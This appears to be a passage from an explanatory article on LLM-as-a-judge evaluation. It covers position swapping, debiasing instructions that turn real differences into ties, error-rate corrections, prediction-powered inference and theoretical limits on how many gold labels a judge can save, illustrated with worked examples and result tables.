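| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
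| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Five of the MT-Bench gains were statistically significant when tested individually: the combined strategy for Claude, Flash and Llama; reasoning for Claude; and swapping for Flash. But Soumik made 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about one would look significant even if no strategy worked. The Holm–Bonferroni correction allows for this by requiring the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

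The combined strategy's gains for Claude (11.5 points) and Flash (7.5 points) remain significant after this correction. The paper's results are inconsistent for a third gain, Claude's improvement from reasoning. With a threshold of 0.0028 at that step, the gain is significant in a regression (*p* = 0.0009) but not in a simpler paired test (*p* = 0.004). Gemini Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant gain, though the study could not reliably detect gains smaller than about four or five points.

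Ties explain part of these results. People called ties on 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons, so a judge that never calls ties can match at most 76% of their labels. Flash called 17 ties under the baseline prompt and 65 under the combined strategy, which probably accounts for some of its improvement. On LLMBar, however, every tie counts as an error. If a share *f* of a judge's verdicts depend on the order of the answers, a single call gets about half of them right, while the swap rule turns them all into ties and lowers accuracy by about *f*/2. GPT-4o's 11-point drop is consistent with order deciding 22% of its verdicts.

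Soumik advises against swapping on data like LLMBar. That is sensible if a team needs a definite verdict on each item, but it doesn't follow for a ranking, because counting a tie as half a win has the same average effect on the win rate as deciding it by coin flip.

The combined strategy may also have made another bias worse. In four of the five judges, it moved the net preference towards the longer, padded version of an answer. GPT-4o's net preference, for example, went from −0.04 to +0.28. The individual shifts are uncertain because there were only 50 pairs, but a team that adopts a strategy because it improves agreement should still repeat its bias tests afterwards.

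### When debiasing turns real differences into ties

Telling a judge to ignore a surface feature can make it ignore quality as well. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (September 2026) examined this with citation-like displays, such as source titles and evidence blocks. When such a display repeated content already in the answer, GPT-5.5 picked the cited version 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. A strict instruction to ignore citations turned all of these verdicts into ties, which was correct.

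The researchers then built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the cited one left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two annotators independently preferred the complete, uncited answer in 91 of the 100 pairs. The judges compared the answers under five increasingly strict instructions and a two-step method. The table shows how often the judges picked the complete answer.

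| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Ignore citation style, length and polish | 99% | 91% | 82.5% | 97% |
| Correctness first, then completeness of support | 99% | 71.5% | 79% | 43% |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 2% | 11% | 15% | 52% |
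| Two-step method | 99% | 100% | 97% | 96.5% |

Nearly all the missing verdicts were ties. The strictest instruction told the judges to disregard missing evidence, so the low figures in that row mostly show that the judges followed the instruction. The row above it is more worrying, because Claude called ties on 28.5% of the comparisons and Gemma on 57% even though the prompt explicitly allowed them to use completeness of support to break a tie.

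The mildest warning caused a drop of at most three points here. On another 100 pairs, where people saw little difference between the answers, it reduced GPT-5.5's preference for the slightly weaker cited answer from 50.5% to zero. A team should therefore try the mildest warning first and use a stricter one only if the bias remains.

Ties like these can create a false winner if one candidate's advantages are subtler than the other's. Suppose X gives better support on 40 of 100 prompts, Y is right and X wrong on another 20, and the two are equal on the remaining 40. With each tie counted as half a win, X should score 60%. If the judge catches all of X's errors but detects better support only 11% of the time, as Claude did under the strictest instruction, X gets credit for about four of its 40 wins and scores 42%. The debiased evaluation then ranks Y above X.

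In the two-step method, the judge first rewrites both answers as lists of claims, reasoning links and missing support, without displaying citations, and then compares the lists. In a test with four answer-writing setups, this removed a false lead for answers with citations. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 scored full answers with citations at 98.2% and equivalent answers without them at 66.6%. With two steps, both scored about 83%. The method costs five to six times as much as a single call, and because the lists include a field for missing support, the judge already does some of the judging in the first step.

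### Correcting a pass-or-fail judge

Adjustment starts from the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of good answers it passes, and TNR, the true negative rate, the share of bad answers it rejects. The judge wrongly passes a share 1 − TNR of the bad answers, so the earlier equation for a lenient judge becomes

observed rate = TPR × true rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true rate)

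Collecting the terms that contain the true rate and dividing gives

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The formula also works for a pairwise judge that never declares a tie, with "X deserves to win" in place of "the answer is good".

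In the next example, the judge catches Y's errors more often than X's. It passes 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 81.5% of X's answers, and the correction gives (0.815 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 70%.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are truly right | 70% | 75% |
| Good answers passed (TPR) | 95% | 95% |
| Bad answers rejected (TNR) | 50% | 80% |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 81.5% | 76.3% |
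| Corrected with each candidate's own error rates | 70% | 75% |
| Corrected with one pooled pair of error rates | 77.0% | 68.0% |

The judge wrongly ranks X first. Correcting each candidate's pass rate with its own error rates restores the right order, while using pooled error rates widens X's false lead from about five points to nine. (The pooled true negative rate is 63.6%, assuming equal numbers of answers from each candidate.) Pooling can never restore the order because it applies the same formula to both pass rates, and if the judge is better than chance, a higher pass rate always gives a higher corrected rate.

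If the error rates are the same for every candidate, the raw ranking is already right, apart from noise. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove this for pass-or-fail judges in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*. A pooled correction can improve the estimated scores, but it can't fix a ranking that is wrong because error rates differ between candidates.

Vossler and colleagues also prove that the result fails with three or more score levels. Suppose a judge turns every 2 into a 3 but scores 1s and 3s correctly. X's answers all deserve a 2, while 40% of Y's deserve a 1 and 60% deserve a 3. Y's true average of 2.2 is higher than X's 2.0, but the judge gives X 3.0 and Y 2.2, even though it would turn a 2 into a 3 for either one. Without gold labels or other knowledge of the judge, collecting more of its scores cannot show which is better.

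### Combining a few gold labels with many verdicts

A correction also adds noise, because the team estimates TPR and TNR from a limited number of gold labels. Dividing by TPR + TNR − 1 then magnifies every error. That divisor is 0.45 for X, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 2.2-point error in the corrected rate.

Suppose the team gets gold labels for 200 randomly chosen answers from each candidate, plus judge verdicts on another 1,000. If the two candidates' samples are independent, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of 6.6 points for Y's corrected five-point lead. Averaging only the 200 gold labels for each candidate would give a standard error of 4.5 points. Here the correction removes the judge's bias, but the result is less precise than an estimate made without the judge.

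*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same data. It takes the judge's average over the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the small one. On X's 200 labelled answers, the judge would typically pass 163 when only 140 are right, an excess of 11.5 points. Subtracting that from 81.5% gives 70%. A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

estimate = gold average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

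Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best λ depends on how closely the verdicts track the gold labels, so a poor judge gets little weight. In the example, the standard error falls to 3.6 points, which is lower than with either alternative but still too large to establish a five-point lead.

The two methods depend on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled answers to be representative of the rest. Suppose the labelled questions were harder and X got only half of them right. The judge would pass 72.5% of X's answers to them, which is 22.5 points too high, and the basic method would subtract that excess and put X at 59%. The error-rate formula would still give 70%, as long as TPR and TNR stayed the same on the harder questions. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. A team can avoid the problem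 by choosing its gold sample at random from each candidate's own test answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested these corrections on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Mistral Large judged the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

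| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| One shared pair of error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful, because TPR + TNR − 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated that model's lead. A second judge gave a similar figure, 13.7, so the overstatement may have arisen because the labelled questions happened to suit Gemma.

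Correcting two models' results with the same judge error rates can mislead when the models are close, even if the judge's error rates for them do not differ significantly and sharing the rates seems justified. In mathematics, the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied.

Fiedler recommends that reports state whether a result is raw or corrected and whether the candidates share error rates. Reports should also give TPR, TNR and TPR + TNR − 1 with confidence intervals, and show how much TPR + TNR − 1 differs between candidates. The intervals around the result should include uncertainty from the gold labels as well as from the test prompts. If the judge is weak or uneven, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

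### A limit on how many gold labels a judge can save

Judging is hardest when the candidate is better than the judge. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. Candidate X gets those 80 right and five more, and candidate Y gets the same 80 right and ten more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers wrong and incorrect answers right. X therefore scores 95 and Y scores 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that such a judge completely reverses the ranking of any group of candidates that all correctly answer every question the judge does.

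Gold labels can correct this, but the judge then saves fewer of them than one might hope. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels for one candidate. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can make the gold labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, however many verdicts the judge adds. They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time but no more often than the candidate is right. The factor is therefore at most two, so the judge can save at most half the gold labels.

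Suppose a candidate answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge correctly grades 90% of its good answers and 90% of its bad ones. The judge then correctly rejects 9% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 9%, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the gold labels (ρ²) is 0.39, and a team that would need 1,000 gold labels without the judge would still need about 610 with it.

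The theorem assumes that the gold labels are pass or fail and come from a random sample, and that the method is unbiased and has no information about which questions the judge finds difficult. Comparing the judge's agreement with the candidate's score makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Many tasks are easier to check than to do, and a judge can save more on those. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, for instance, the upper limit rises from two to four.

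A judge that is more accurate than the candidate may still save little labeling. In the earlier example, the judge grades 81.5% of X's answers correctly and X answers only 70% of the questions correctly, yet the factor is just 1.4 for X, compared with 2.4 for Y. Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for models from 2023 and 2024 and found that it stayed below two on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts on MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are out of date, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

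### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

One way around the limit is to accept a little bias in exchange for less noise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (April 2026), Shen, Balashankar and colleagues proposed estimating the candidate's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, while keeping the error rates within plausible ranges. The method picks the combination of rates that makes the gold labels and the judge's verdicts most likely.

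The ranges come from the gold labels. For example, if the judge caught 8 of 10 labelled failures, the method would keep the judge's catch rate between about 60% and 88%, the middle 75% of the values consistent with that result. (The paper calls a failure a "positive", so this rate is the TPR in the paper but the TNR in the equation above.) More labels narrow the range. If the true rate lies outside the range, the estimate will be biased, and with a 75% range that should happen fairly often.

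Shen and colleagues report up to about 9% lower mean squared error than comparable methods. A version that sets separate ranges according to the judge's confidence had up to about 30% lower error than the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. Since squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, achieving the same reductions by adding labels would take up to about 10% and 43% more of them. This helps a team that can collect only a few dozen gold labels, but it doesn't remove the need for them.

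The method estimates each candidate's failure rate separately, and lower error on each estimate doesn't guarantee a better ranking. If the true error rate falls inside the range for candidate X but outside it for candidate Y, the correction adds a bias that differs between them. When two candidates are close, unbiased estimates with wider intervals are safer, even if they leave the winner undecided.
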